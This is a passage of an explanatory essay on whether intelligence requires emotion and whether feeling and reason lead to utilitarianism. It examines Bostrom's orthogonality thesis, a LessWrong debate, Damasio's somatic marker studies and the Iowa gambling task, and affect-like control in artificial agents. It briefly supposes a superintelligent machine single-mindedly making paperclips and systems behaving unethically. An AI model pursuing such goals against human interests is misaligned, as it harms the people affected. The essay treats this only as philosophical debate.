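# Does intelligence require emotion, and do emotion and reason lead to utilitarianism?

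## What is the claim, and what steps does it take?

Some philosophers and forum writers hold that a truly intelligent being must have feelings, and that it learns from them what is good and bad. They add that accurate reasoning then makes it a utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, no matter whose it is.

The claim packs together five steps, and a reader can accept some of them and refuse others:

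1. Intelligence of the relevant kind requires affect, the family of states (pleasures, pains, moods, emotions) in which things strike a subject as good or bad.
2. Through affect a being learns that pleasure is good and suffering bad.
3. Accurate reasoning extends this from the being's own feelings to everyone's.
4. Equal concern for everyone means adding up welfare and seeking the largest total.
5. Whoever knows all this acts on it.

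Step 1 is about whether thinking requires emotion. The other four are about where feeling and reasoning lead, and they could be true even if step 1 is false. Perhaps a mind can be brilliant without feeling anything, but any mind that does feel and reasons well becomes a utilitarian. Or thinking might require emotion, but feeling and reasoning might not lead to any particular morality.

Much of the interest in the claim comes from the debate about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A woman saving for a piano wants the money as a means to buy it, but she may want to play for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal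 is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. If all five steps hold, the thesis is false, because a sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maker would realize that paperclips don't matter and stop making them.

### Jonatas Müller's post and Carl Shulman's reconstruction

The fullest forum statement of the argument is Jonatas Müller's *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a short essay he posted on 10 March 2013 to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Its score is −17, and several commenters told him they could not follow it. It is still worth reading because it covers nearly every step from feelings to utilitarianism.

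He begins by arguing that we might be living in a simulation, and so be wrong about physics, other people and everything else we learn through the senses, but that we can't be wrong in that way about a feeling while we are having it. In the comments, he gives the example of a man who kisses a woman. She may be only computer data, but the man still had the good feeling. He therefore thinks we have better grounds for basing value on good and bad feelings than on anything else. On his account, people's tastes differ only in what causes the good feeling, and everything else they value is either a means to good feelings or a mistake. He challenged his readers to name a value that he could not reduce in this way. One reader offered his own wish to know more about the future, which he expected to bring him less good feeling than other uses of his time.

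This half of the essay commits him to moral realism and hedonism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so tormenting a cat for fun would be wrong even in a town where everybody enjoyed watching it. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. A hedonist values a holiday only for the enjoyment in it and any enjoyment it leads to later.

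In the other half of the argument, Jonatas Müller holds that the self that lasts through time is an illusion, and that the person who wakes in your bed tomorrow has no closer connection to you than a stranger does. If so, nobody has a logical ground for favouring their own future over other people's. That leaves impartiality, which gives equal interests equal weight whoever has them, so a stranger's headache counts as much as one's own. He allows a small discount for uncertainty about other people's feelings. Someone who is 100% certain of their own feelings and, say, 95% certain that other people have any might give their own about 5% more weight.

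He concludes that a superintelligence would find both matters trivial and would take the point of view of every sentient being at once, including animals and possible aliens. This conclusion depends largely on his definition of general superintelligence as something that surpasses humans in every domain, including philosophy. By this definition, a machine that outdid every engineer alive but kept making paperclips would be only narrowly superintelligent, because its goal would be philosophically stupid. He also concedes that human error could produce powerful systems that behave unethically, and calls this the most serious existential risk. He and Bostrom are therefore closer on what people might actually build than his title suggests.

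The first reply came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, who tried to say in five points what the essay meant:

- Pleasure and pain motivate, by their nature, the brains and algorithms that run on them.
- People's differing attitudes, intuitions and desires all reduce to vehicles of pleasure or pain.
- An intelligent being that reflects on its own desires therefore becomes an egoistic hedonist, out for its own pleasure.
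- It then notices that a lasting self is hard to fit into a physical world, and that egoism without an ego makes no sense.
- What is left is hedonism on nobody's behalf in particular, and the attempt to satisfy all desires together turns this into total, additive utilitarianism.

Jonatas Müller accepted the summary with one change. He wanted value to consist in "good and bad feelings", because he found the utilitarian terms "pleasure" and "pain" too narrow and too human. His list of good feelings includes love, curiosity, self-esteem and a sense of meaning.

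Shulman's first three points explain how feeling leads to hedonism (step 2), his fourth is an argument for impartiality (step 3), and his last introduces the adding up (step 4). The adding up is largely Shulman's own. The essay requires only that a superintelligence take account of everyone's valid preferences, and gives no rule for weighing one being's good feelings against another's bad ones. Shulman reported the argument without endorsing it. He doubted both that felt pleasure shows what is good and that a being should look past its own pleasure.

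He also asked whether utilitarianism was supposed to motivate any reasoner who discovered it. That is step 5. Further down *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Jonatas Müller answers that motivation ought to follow reason. In humans it often doesn't, because evolution left them with primitive drives and a weak intellect, but he expects no such gap in a far more intelligent agent that people design or that redesigns itself. The nearest general position in philosophy is moral internalism, which holds that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right thereby has some motive, or at least some reason, to do it. If a man agrees that he ought to visit his sick mother but feels no pull to go, one kind of internalist suspects that he doesn't mean what he says.

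### Who holds that intelligence requires feeling

None of this includes step 1. Jonatas Müller says in the comments that people could make machines without consciousness, or without the capacity for good and bad feelings. Such a machine would have to infer that feelings exist by studying living creatures and their culture, or perhaps deduce it from scratch. If it did neither, it might conclude that there are no moral truths and find no reason to act one way or another. He thinks feeling is the best evidence about value, but that a being can be intelligent without feeling. A commenter on a later essay, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, similarly worries that an AI that never experiences pleasure or suffering may have no access to the moral facts.

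The extreme case is a being that is conscious and intelligent but has no affect at all, which philosophers call a Vulcan, after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. Most people come close to this state briefly when they read something like the bus timetable of a town they will never visit. They see the print and understand it but find nothing there to like or dislike, and a Vulcan would experience everything this way.

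The science writer Michael Chorost does assert step 1, in Slate's *The Philosophical Argument Against A.I. Killing Us All* (2016). He argues that an entity must be able to feel in order to value something, so until an AI has feelings it will be unable to want anything, let alone fight humanity for it. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go but took no pleasure in winning and couldn't say that it would rather play chess today. But AlphaGo played superbly, so skill evidently doesn't require feeling, even if wanting does, as Chorost argues.

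The rest of Chorost's essay is partly similar to Jonatas Müller's. Chorost says that sensations evolved as a shortcut to knowing what is beneficial, and that machines might acquire them if robots had to evolve in a lethally complex environment. Sensations would lead to simple moral intuitions. For the next step, he borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's "escalator" of reasoning. A man who claims more nuts than his neighbour has to give a reason, which others can then question and apply to cases he did not have in mind. Machines would have to reason this way too, because they would need to bargain with humans. Chorost says the escalator leads to "greater benevolence", but he does not say it leads as far as utilitarianism.

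Other writers assert a version of step 1 that leaves out the experience of emotion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in 1986 whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions, a remark that Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, traces to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. In an interview with Edge, Minsky described emotions as "different types of thinking", each a different arrangement of mental resources. In a frightened person, for example, the parts of the mind that select goals have a particular bias. Bill Hibbard argues in SSEC's *Super-intelligent Machines Must Love All Humans* that intelligence needs learning, and that values, which he equates with emotions, guide learning by reinforcing some behaviours and discouraging others.

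Every affective state has a valence, meaning that it is positive, like the pleasure of a warm bath, or negative, like the pain of toothache. An emotion is an affective state about something in particular, which changes attention, the body and readiness to act. Someone afraid of a dog watches the dog, feels their heart pound and prepares to run. The University of Edinburgh's *Can Computers Have Emotions?* gives much the same definition and includes "feelings" in it, but the feeling can be considered separately from the control. Felt affect is affect that is consciously experienced, while functional affect is any internal state that plays the same part in controlling thought and action, whether or not anyone feels it. For example, a phone with a low battery dims its screen and shuts down background tasks, somewhat as hunger makes an animal save energy, but few people think the phone feels hungry.

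Minsky's and Hibbard's reasons support the claim that intelligence needs functional affect. Step 2 needs felt affect because, according to Jonatas Müller, experiencing pain is what reveals that it is bad. So an argument for step 1 could succeed for functional affect without supporting step 2.

### What "intelligence" and "requires" mean

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This is instrumental intelligence, which a traveller uses to find a way to the airport during a rail strike. Bostrom deliberately distinguishes it from rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this may well be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. General intelligence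 in a broad sense also includes the ability to examine and revise one's own ends, as when the same traveller wonders in the taxi whether the trip is worth making.

The philosophers Vincent Müller (not to be confused with Jonatas Müller) and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for AI as an existential risk uses "intelligence" in both senses. They say the premise that humans would lose control needs general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis needs the instrumental kind. Defenders of step 1 can also blur the two senses. Even if they show that nobody can rethink their ends without feelings, they have not shown that nobody can plan without them.

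The word "requires" is even less precise. Sometimes the requirement comes from a definition. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) suggests that we may prefer to define intelligence as empathetic understanding, the capacity to explore, compare and use "arbitrarily alien state-spaces of experience". Anyone may define the word this way. An unfeeling planner would then no longer count as intelligent, though it would plan as well as before.

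Chorost makes a bolder claim. He says that any independent action requires wanting, and that wanting requires feeling. Read strictly, this covers every possible mind, so one coherent example of a Vulcan that pursues its own ends would refute it.

A more modest claim is that an unfeeling intelligence is conceivable, but no realistic process of evolution or engineering will produce one. Sloman (1990), in a message to an online discussion group, agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world, and pointed to a paper he had written with Monica Croucher, *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*. Luiz Pessoa's view that emotion is essential to cognition draws on similar cases. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) describes one in which a car breaks down in the desert and urgency drives its owner to a quick fix, where a calm AI might waste time on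 a proper repair. The blog's author is unconvinced, with some reason. A calm planner would also hurry if it kept track of the drinking water.

The requirement may instead apply only to humans. Humans need a larynx to speak, but a loudspeaker can produce speech without one. Similarly, human reasoning may depend on emotion because of how human brains happen to work. Studies of people bear most directly on this reading.

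The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possible agents. Bostrom says that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. The claim that intelligence requires emotion therefore directly contradicts the thesis only if it applies to every possible mind, though a requirement that held only in practice would still matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what real machines will be like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defenders of the thesis blur this distinction. They retreat to the claim that intelligence and motivation can be separated in theory, then write as if we should expect almost no relation between them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is explicit that the thesis should be true as a matter of fact, not because of a convenient definition.

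### The four parts of utilitarianism

In its classical form utilitarianism takes welfare to be pleasure minus suffering. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, gives the standard definition: an act is right exactly when nothing else the agent could do would yield a larger surplus of pleasure over pain, and that fact is also what makes it right. A nurse with one dose of painkiller left gives it to whoever will get the most relief from it, even if her own brother is in the next bed. In symbols, act *a* is right when

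W(*a*) ≥ W(*b*) for every available act *b*, where W(*a*) = w₁(*a*) + w₂(*a*) + … + wₙ(*a*)

and wᵢ(*a*) is the pleasure minus pain that individual *i* will have if the agent does *a*. Four separate ideas sit in that line.

| Part | Where it appears in the formula | Someone who accepts it and is no utilitarian | Which step argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging acts by their results | Only what follows from *a* enters W | An egoist who asks of every act what it will bring her | None |
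| Welfare as the only value | Each w measures pleasure and pain and nothing else | A father who cares about happiness alone, and only his family's | Step 2 |
| Impartiality | No individual's w has a larger weight | A judge who upholds equal rights whatever the total | Step 3 |
| Adding up | The plus signs | A nationalist who sums the welfare of compatriots and ignores foreigners | Step 4 |

Aggregation means combining the welfare of different individuals into one ranking of outcomes, and adding is one of several ways to do it. Five friends choosing a restaurant could go where their total enjoyment is greatest, or where the least happy of them is as happy as possible, and these may be different restaurants.

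An argument can therefore succeed and still fall well short of utilitarianism. Sharon Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that people directly observe the intrinsic goodness of pleasure and badness of pain. If she is right, step 2 is much stronger, but adding up pleasure and pain still needs a justification. None of the five steps includes an argument that only results make an act right. Jonatas Müller assumes this when he tells a commenter that ethics is about defining what is good and how to cause it. Yet a person could agree that only feelings have value, and that everyone's count equally, and still refuse to frame an innocent man to calm a dangerous crowd. Chorost's escalator also leaves a gap between fairness and maximizing total welfare. A tribe whose members must justify every share of the nuts may well settle on equal shares, but if some members are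 much hungrier than others, equal shares will not produce the most welfare.

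## Do people who lose emotion lose the ability to decide?

The best-known evidence for step 1 comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, above the eye sockets and near the midline. This region receives information from all the senses and exchanges signals with the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the amygdala, which is important for emotion. It also sends signals to the centres that control sweating, heartbeat and other automatic functions, so it is well placed to connect a person's thoughts with their bodily reactions.

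The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. In 1848 a blasting accident drove an iron rod up through his eye socket and out of the top of his skull. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review, recounts that he seemed as intelligent as before, but he could no longer hold down a job, he took risks with money, and his family relationships broke down.

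Much more detailed evidence comes from a modern patient known as Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied at the University of Iowa. Because of a brain tumour, Elliot lost the ventromedial region on both sides of his brain and some of the tissue around it. Dunn and colleagues report that his scores on intellectual tests afterwards were normal and often better than normal. He could pay attention, hold things in mind, make sensible estimates and switch between rules, and he still knew how people ought to behave in company. But he couldn't plan ahead or make decisions, especially about personal matters, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities.

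*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes similar problems in other patients with the same damage. People who had been intelligent and successful struggled to plan a day's work, let alone the next few years, and lost money, reputation and family through their choices. Their IQ, language and logic remained normal.

Damasio noticed that these patients also showed and felt less emotion than their situations called for. He and his colleagues tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly in response to something startling or moving. They compared healthy people, people with damage outside the frontal lobes, and patients with ventromedial damage who made bad decisions in everyday life. All three groups responded normally to a loud noise, but the ventromedial patients, unlike the others, responded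 no more to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes than to landscapes.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio concluded that the patients decided badly because they had lost an emotional signal that normally helps people reason. He called this signal a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a woman's cousin asks her for a loan, and he never repaid the last one. On Damasio's account, her decision goes roughly like this:

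1. When the cousin failed to repay her, she was angry and her stomach tightened. Her ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that state of her body.
2. When he asks again, she recalls the facts and imagines what might happen. The stored link becomes active too, and triggers the amygdala and other structures that produce emotional reactions.
3. Her stomach tightens again. Alternatively, the parts of her brain that represent her body behave as if it had, and her stomach does nothing. Damasio calls these routes the "body loop" and the "as if body loop".
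4. The bodily pattern occurs together with the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. She may notice a gut feeling, or she may notice nothing and simply lean towards refusing.
5. She quickly drops the options with bad markers. The rest get more of her attention, and she can weigh their costs and benefits by ordinary reasoning.

Damasio says that without markers, all the options look about equally good. The person must then either reason through every one, which is slow and prone to error, or pick one on impulse.

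On this account, emotion plays a smaller part than step 1 may suggest. People still rely heavily on reasoning to decide, and the markers help mainly by shortening the list of options when the future is uncertain and time is limited. A planner that could compare far more options in the same time might need them less. Damasio also says that markers can work without the person being conscious of them. So even if he is right, the functional affect that decisions need is not necessarily felt.

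### The Iowa gambling task

The patients did well on standard tests, so Damasio's group needed a new one that would reveal their problem in the laboratory. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues devised a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and draws one card at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player does not know in advance.

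| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total gain | Total penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists deck A's penalties card by card as $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350. Ten cards from deck A therefore bring in 10 × $100 = $1,000 and cost $1,250, a loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C bring in 10 × $50 = $500 and cost 5 × $50 = $250, a profit of $250. The decks that pay more per card lose money overall, and someone who drew only from them would be down $2,500 by the end, more than the loan.

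In the first study, 44 healthy people tried all four decks and gradually settled on C and D by about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mostly from A and B until they had lost the loan and had to borrow more. Healthy players improved with repetition, but Elliot played several times and never learned. Damasio argues that players can't solve the game by arithmetic. When his group asked healthy players with excellent memories to keep track aloud, even they couldn't give the net result for each deck. He thinks players have to sense which decks are risky, much as people do when choosing a business partner.

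In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues tested whether that sense comes before knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played while the researchers recorded their skin conductance, particularly in the few seconds before each choice. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they thought was going on. On average, healthy players began to voice a hunch about the decks around card 50 and could explain the game around card 80.

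The researchers reported that healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat when about to draw from a bad one, before they had a hunch about which were which. About 30% of these players never could explain the game but still played normally. The patients never developed the sweating response, and the half of them who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing badly. The researchers concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does", and that without such biases, knowledge may not be enough to ensure good choices.

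### How much did the players know?

The 1997 researchers asked players to tell them everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such open questions, perhaps because they are unsure of what they have noticed. For *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland therefore ran the game again with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions. The other rated each deck, estimated its average result and penalties, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

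The two groups played about equally well, so the longer questionnaire doesn't seem to have taught anyone the game. But it revealed far more knowledge than the shorter one. From the first check, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the two best decks in their experience so far. More players knew this than acted on it, and those who chose well could nearly always report something that would justify the choice. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 study's evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

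Their result means that unconscious signals aren't needed to explain how healthy people play, but it doesn't rule them out. They acknowledge that someone can know a deck is bad and still avoid it for another reason. They also didn't measure skin conductance, so they couldn't check directly whether knowledge or sweating came first.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on players not knowing which decks were best. Under the theory, emotional signals help people think and act, whether or not the signals are conscious and however much the person knows. In their view, the patients who understood the game and still lost are what the theory predicts. They also cited the students who knew the best decks but didn't always choose them as evidence that knowledge alone is not enough.

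Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the students' choices more simply: anyone still unsure about the decks has good reason to keep trying them. They also found that at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones. There was no statistically significant evidence that Bechara's players had begun to sweat more before drawing from the $100 decks by an earlier point in the game, so knowing which decks were good could have caused the sweating. Dunn and colleagues regard the Iowa group's emphasis on emotion, whether or not people know the facts, as something of a retreat, because the group had earlier stressed learning without awareness.

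The debate has continued. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a later review, compares the hypothesis with cognitive explanations and describes it as the claim that emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) re-examined the same students' choices.

The retreat barely weakens step 1, because a person can need emotion to decide well even when fully aware of what they know. Whether the emotional signal causes the good decisions matters more.

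### Do bodily signals cause good decisions?

Other laboratories have usually found the same pattern of choices as the Iowa group. Fewer have measured skin conductance, and although most of these found more sweating before bad choices, the reason for the sweating is unclear. In the original game, the bad decks also have the biggest wins and losses. Dunn and colleagues describe a version by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the bigger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. The sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake, not whether the choice is bad. Damasio's group answered that a marker can also signal that something is good. That is possible, but the player would then need some signal besides sweating to decide whether to take the card.

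Some people also learn the game without the warning response. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, though the moderate players had learned to avoid them too.

A more direct test is to study people whose brains get less information from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that produce automatic reactions such as sweating stop working. Six people with this condition did better at the game than healthy players. People whose spinal cord had been severed at the neck did as well as anyone else. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these people still had signals from the face or from hormones, or that their brains used the as-if loop. But brain scans of people with long-standing autonomic failure show a loss of tissue in areas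 that represent the body, which weakens the reply about the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues complain that so many alternative routes make it nearly impossible to prove the hypothesis wrong.

These cases count against the idea that decisions depend on the body itself. They are much weaker evidence about emotion, since a person can be frightened without a racing heart. Naccache and colleagues studied a patient, RMB, who poses a more serious problem for the idea that decisions depend on emotion. RMB had damage that included part of that frontal region and did badly at the game, yet reported normal feelings about emotional pictures and had normal bodily reactions to them. At least in this case, something other than a general loss of emotion seems to have caused the bad choices.

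### Learning that the rules have changed

One possible explanation is difficulty with reversal learning, which means changing one's behaviour when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. The gambling task requires this because the bad decks look best at first. Deck B, for example, pays $100 a card for several cards before its first $1,250 penalty. A player who can't revise a good first impression of the deck will keep choosing from it.

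There is good evidence that the patients have difficulty changing a learned response. In a study by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen for points and leave another alone. When the researchers swapped the patterns, the patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept responding as before. Fellows and Farah later rearranged the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer began with an advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. If they had lost a signal needed to tell good decks from bad ones, they should have struggled with this version too.

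Bechara and colleagues reply that changing course requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is emotional. They add that their patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often. Many of these patients also do very well on a standard card-sorting test that requires people to drop an old rule. Maia and McClelland answer that card-sorting involves a different kind of switching, which depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also argue that the ventromedial cortex has separate connections to the centres that control bodily reactions and to the striatum, an area deeper in the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the relevant parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning.

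If the reversal-learning explanation is right, the same injury could have dulled the patients' emotions and impaired their decisions separately, without the first causing the second. But the signal to the striatum would still carry information about what is rewarding, and some people would count that as functional affect. So the explanation weakens Damasio's account of the body's role more than it weakens the broader idea that deciding requires some way of registering good and bad.

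Emotion can also make decisions worse. In an investment game run by Shiv and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage outperformed healthy players because recent wins and losses affected the patients' choices less. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotion sometimes helps decisions and sometimes disrupts them, and they list when it does each as a question for future research.

### Losing drive, and what remains

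Dunn and colleagues also mention that the patients may be able to tell which decks are bad but not care enough to avoid them. Apathy is a recognized symptom of ventromedial damage, and it could explain both the bad choices and the missing warning response.

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, can cause a more extreme loss of drive called athymhormia, or auto-activation deficit. People who have it start very little on their own and may sit for hours doing nothing, but if someone gives them a problem, they can often solve it. Elliot, by contrast, did take up activities and business ventures, but unsuitable ones. Athymhormia fits the view that intelligence needs something else to set it going, but it doesn't show that the missing thing is feeling, because the basal ganglia also help to start actions.

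An intelligence test likewise supplies the problem and the reason to work on it. The patients' normal scores therefore show that much of what people ordinarily call intelligence can survive a serious loss of emotion. They don't show that all instrumental intelligence survives, because planning a working day also requires finding means to ends, and Damasio's patients were bad at that. A defender of step 1 can reasonably say that the tests miss an important part of intelligence, but still has to show that the loss of emotion caused the patients' poor planning. The studies of reversal learning leave this in doubt.

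None of these people had lost affect altogether, either. The ventromedial patients in Damasio's studies reacted normally to loud noises and sweated normally when they lost money in the game. They lacked the usual response to emotional pictures, but this improved when the researchers told them to look carefully. They also kept reaching for the $100 decks, which suggests that winning still appealed to them. A philosophical Vulcan would prefer $100 to $50 only if it wanted the money for a reason unrelated to feeling. Studies of these patients can't show whether such a being could want anything, because the patients all still wanted things.

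## Can something that is not felt do the work of emotion?

Another way to test step 1 is to list the jobs that emotion does in people and ask whether a mechanism that feels nothing could do each one. Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* lists twelve, including directing attention and controlling memory. The jobs that matter most for step 1 are interrupting a plan, managing competing motives, picking out what is relevant and assigning value to outcomes.

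### Interrupting plans and managing motives

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in 1967 that a mind that has many goals but works on one thing at a time needs a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. He thought emotion provides that interruption. For example, when a woman absorbed in a crossword smells smoke, fear makes her drop it and look for the fire.

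Engineers can build an interrupt without building a feeling, as in a laptop that saves your work when its battery is nearly flat. Scheutz describes a fear-like state simple enough that it doesn't need to represent the world. It consists of a danger sensor, a circuit that adds up recent danger signals, and a connection to the agent's movements that makes the agent keep further from danger as the total rises.

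In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), Sloman and Croucher argue that a robot with many motives, and too little time and knowledge to act on them all, needs to rank them and to let an important one disturb its work on the others. A father trying to finish a report while his daughter is in surgery, for example, keeps thinking about the hospital. They expected a robot with the right kind of mind to get into similar states.

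Sloman later doubted that the word "emotion" refers to a single kind of thing. Scheutz, who worked with him, calls affect a cluster concept, meaning that no set of features belongs to all affective states and only to them. If so, whether robots need emotions has no single answer, and it is better to ask about one function of emotion at a time.

Scheutz also shows how something like a mood could manage a goal. A robot needs directions but doesn't know that the room is too noisy for its speech recognition to work. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, P for recent success and N for recent failure. Each failure moves N part of the way towards 1, and both numbers gradually fall back to 0 when nothing happens. Before asking again, the robot estimates what another attempt is worth:

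(1 + P² − N²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

Suppose the robot puts its chance of success at 0.5, the benefit of directions at 10 and the cost of asking at 2. It has had no recent successes, and each failure moves N half of the remaining distance to 1. If we ignore the gradual fall, the estimates are:

| Failed attempts | N | 1 − N² | Worth of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
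| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.23 | −0.83 |

After three failures the robot stops asking, and the arithmetic behind this does not depend on how failure feels. Scheutz calls this kind of mood a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records of what works. It shares a fault with human moods, because failing at something unrelated would also make the robot less likely to ask.

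### Picking out what is relevant

Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, explains the frame problem with a phone call. Suppose an early AI system that reasons by formal logic has to ring someone whose number it has. Before it can conclude that dialling will work, it also needs a statement that dialling doesn't change the number. It needs similar statements about everything else that dialling leaves unchanged, such as the position of the phone and the colour of the walls. Researchers have largely solved this technical problem by giving systems a general rule that things stay the same unless something acts on them.

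Philosophers took a broader problem from it. Almost any fact could matter to what you are doing, and you could draw endless conclusions from what you know. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa pointed out that you would seemingly have to examine everything to know what you could ignore.

De Sousa answers that emotions make some things stand out and keep the rest out of mind. He compares them to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Vision works fast because it uses limited information and ignores much of what you know. He thinks emotions temporarily narrow our thinking in a similar way.

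On his account, we learn what to feel from "paradigm scenarios", typical situations paired with normal responses, which we pick up first as small children and later from stories and culture. Seager gives the example of a pilot who wasn't born afraid of red lights but is instantly terrified when one comes on in the cockpit. The account is also meant to explain some serious mistakes. Seager describes a man filling a petrol tanker with water to force out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He surely knew that petrol vapour burns, but the danger didn't stand out to him.

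Seager adds a theory of what emotions show us. When a dog frightens you, the dog seems threatening. De Sousa thinks value properties like this exist in the world, while Seager thinks the mind projects them onto it, as many philosophers believe it does with colour. On Seager's view, these properties still depend on what the surroundings allow a creature to do.

This theory is about conscious experience, but the solution to the frame problem doesn't obviously depend on consciousness. Seager admits that nobody can yet explain how the brain directs emotion to what is actually relevant. In the pilot's case, training has linked the light to danger, and a machine could learn the same link. This learning is then most of what makes the light stand out as relevant, whether or not fear comes with it.

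Seager thinks machines are bad at judging what is relevant, and he supports this with examples from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It could solve x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the answer to x + 40,000 = 100,000. Language models have since become far better at arithmetic and conversation without anyone giving them feelings.

### Assigning value to outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many such programs keep a value function, V, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, a program using a method called temporal-difference learning corrects its estimate:

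V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the program was in, s′ is the one it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The number γ sets how much future reward counts, and α sets how large each correction is. The part in square brackets is the difference between how things turned out and the program's earlier estimate.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is learning the way back to its charger. The hallway has a value of 4, and the kitchen doorway, which is close to the charger, has a value of 10. Moving from the hallway to the doorway uses some battery, so r = −1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the part in brackets is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 4. The move went better than estimated, so the value of the hallway rises to 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4. If the robot had ended up under the sofa, which has a value of 2, the part in brackets would have been −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −3.2, and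 the value of the hallway would have fallen to 3.68.

Like Damasio's somatic markers, these values mark a situation as good or bad based on experience, so some people call them functional affect. Scheutz includes them in his list, but says most researchers who study such internal evaluations don't describe them as affective.

There are good reasons to deny that they are affect. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that pleasure and pain occur at particular times. The belief that stubbing your toe hurts lasts for years but isn't a pain, and the stored value of the hallway is more like that belief. The part in brackets is a better candidate, because it arises at a particular moment and can be positive or negative. But Williams notes that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. People also act directly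 to change their feelings, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache, whereas the vacuum cleaner does nothing to change its own error signal.

Neither answer supports the view that intelligence requires feelings. If these numbers are functional affect, affect can assign value to outcomes without being felt. If they aren't affect at all, something other than affect can assign that value, which is a bigger problem for step 1.

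### Scheutz's simulated agents

For about ten years, Scheutz and his colleagues tested whether affective control helps artificial agents. Their agents live on an endless plane, where they must find food to survive and reproduce, and sometimes compete for it. At each step, every agent senses its surroundings and chooses an action. The researchers typically counted how many agents of each kind were alive after many generations, and averaged the results over many starting arrangements.

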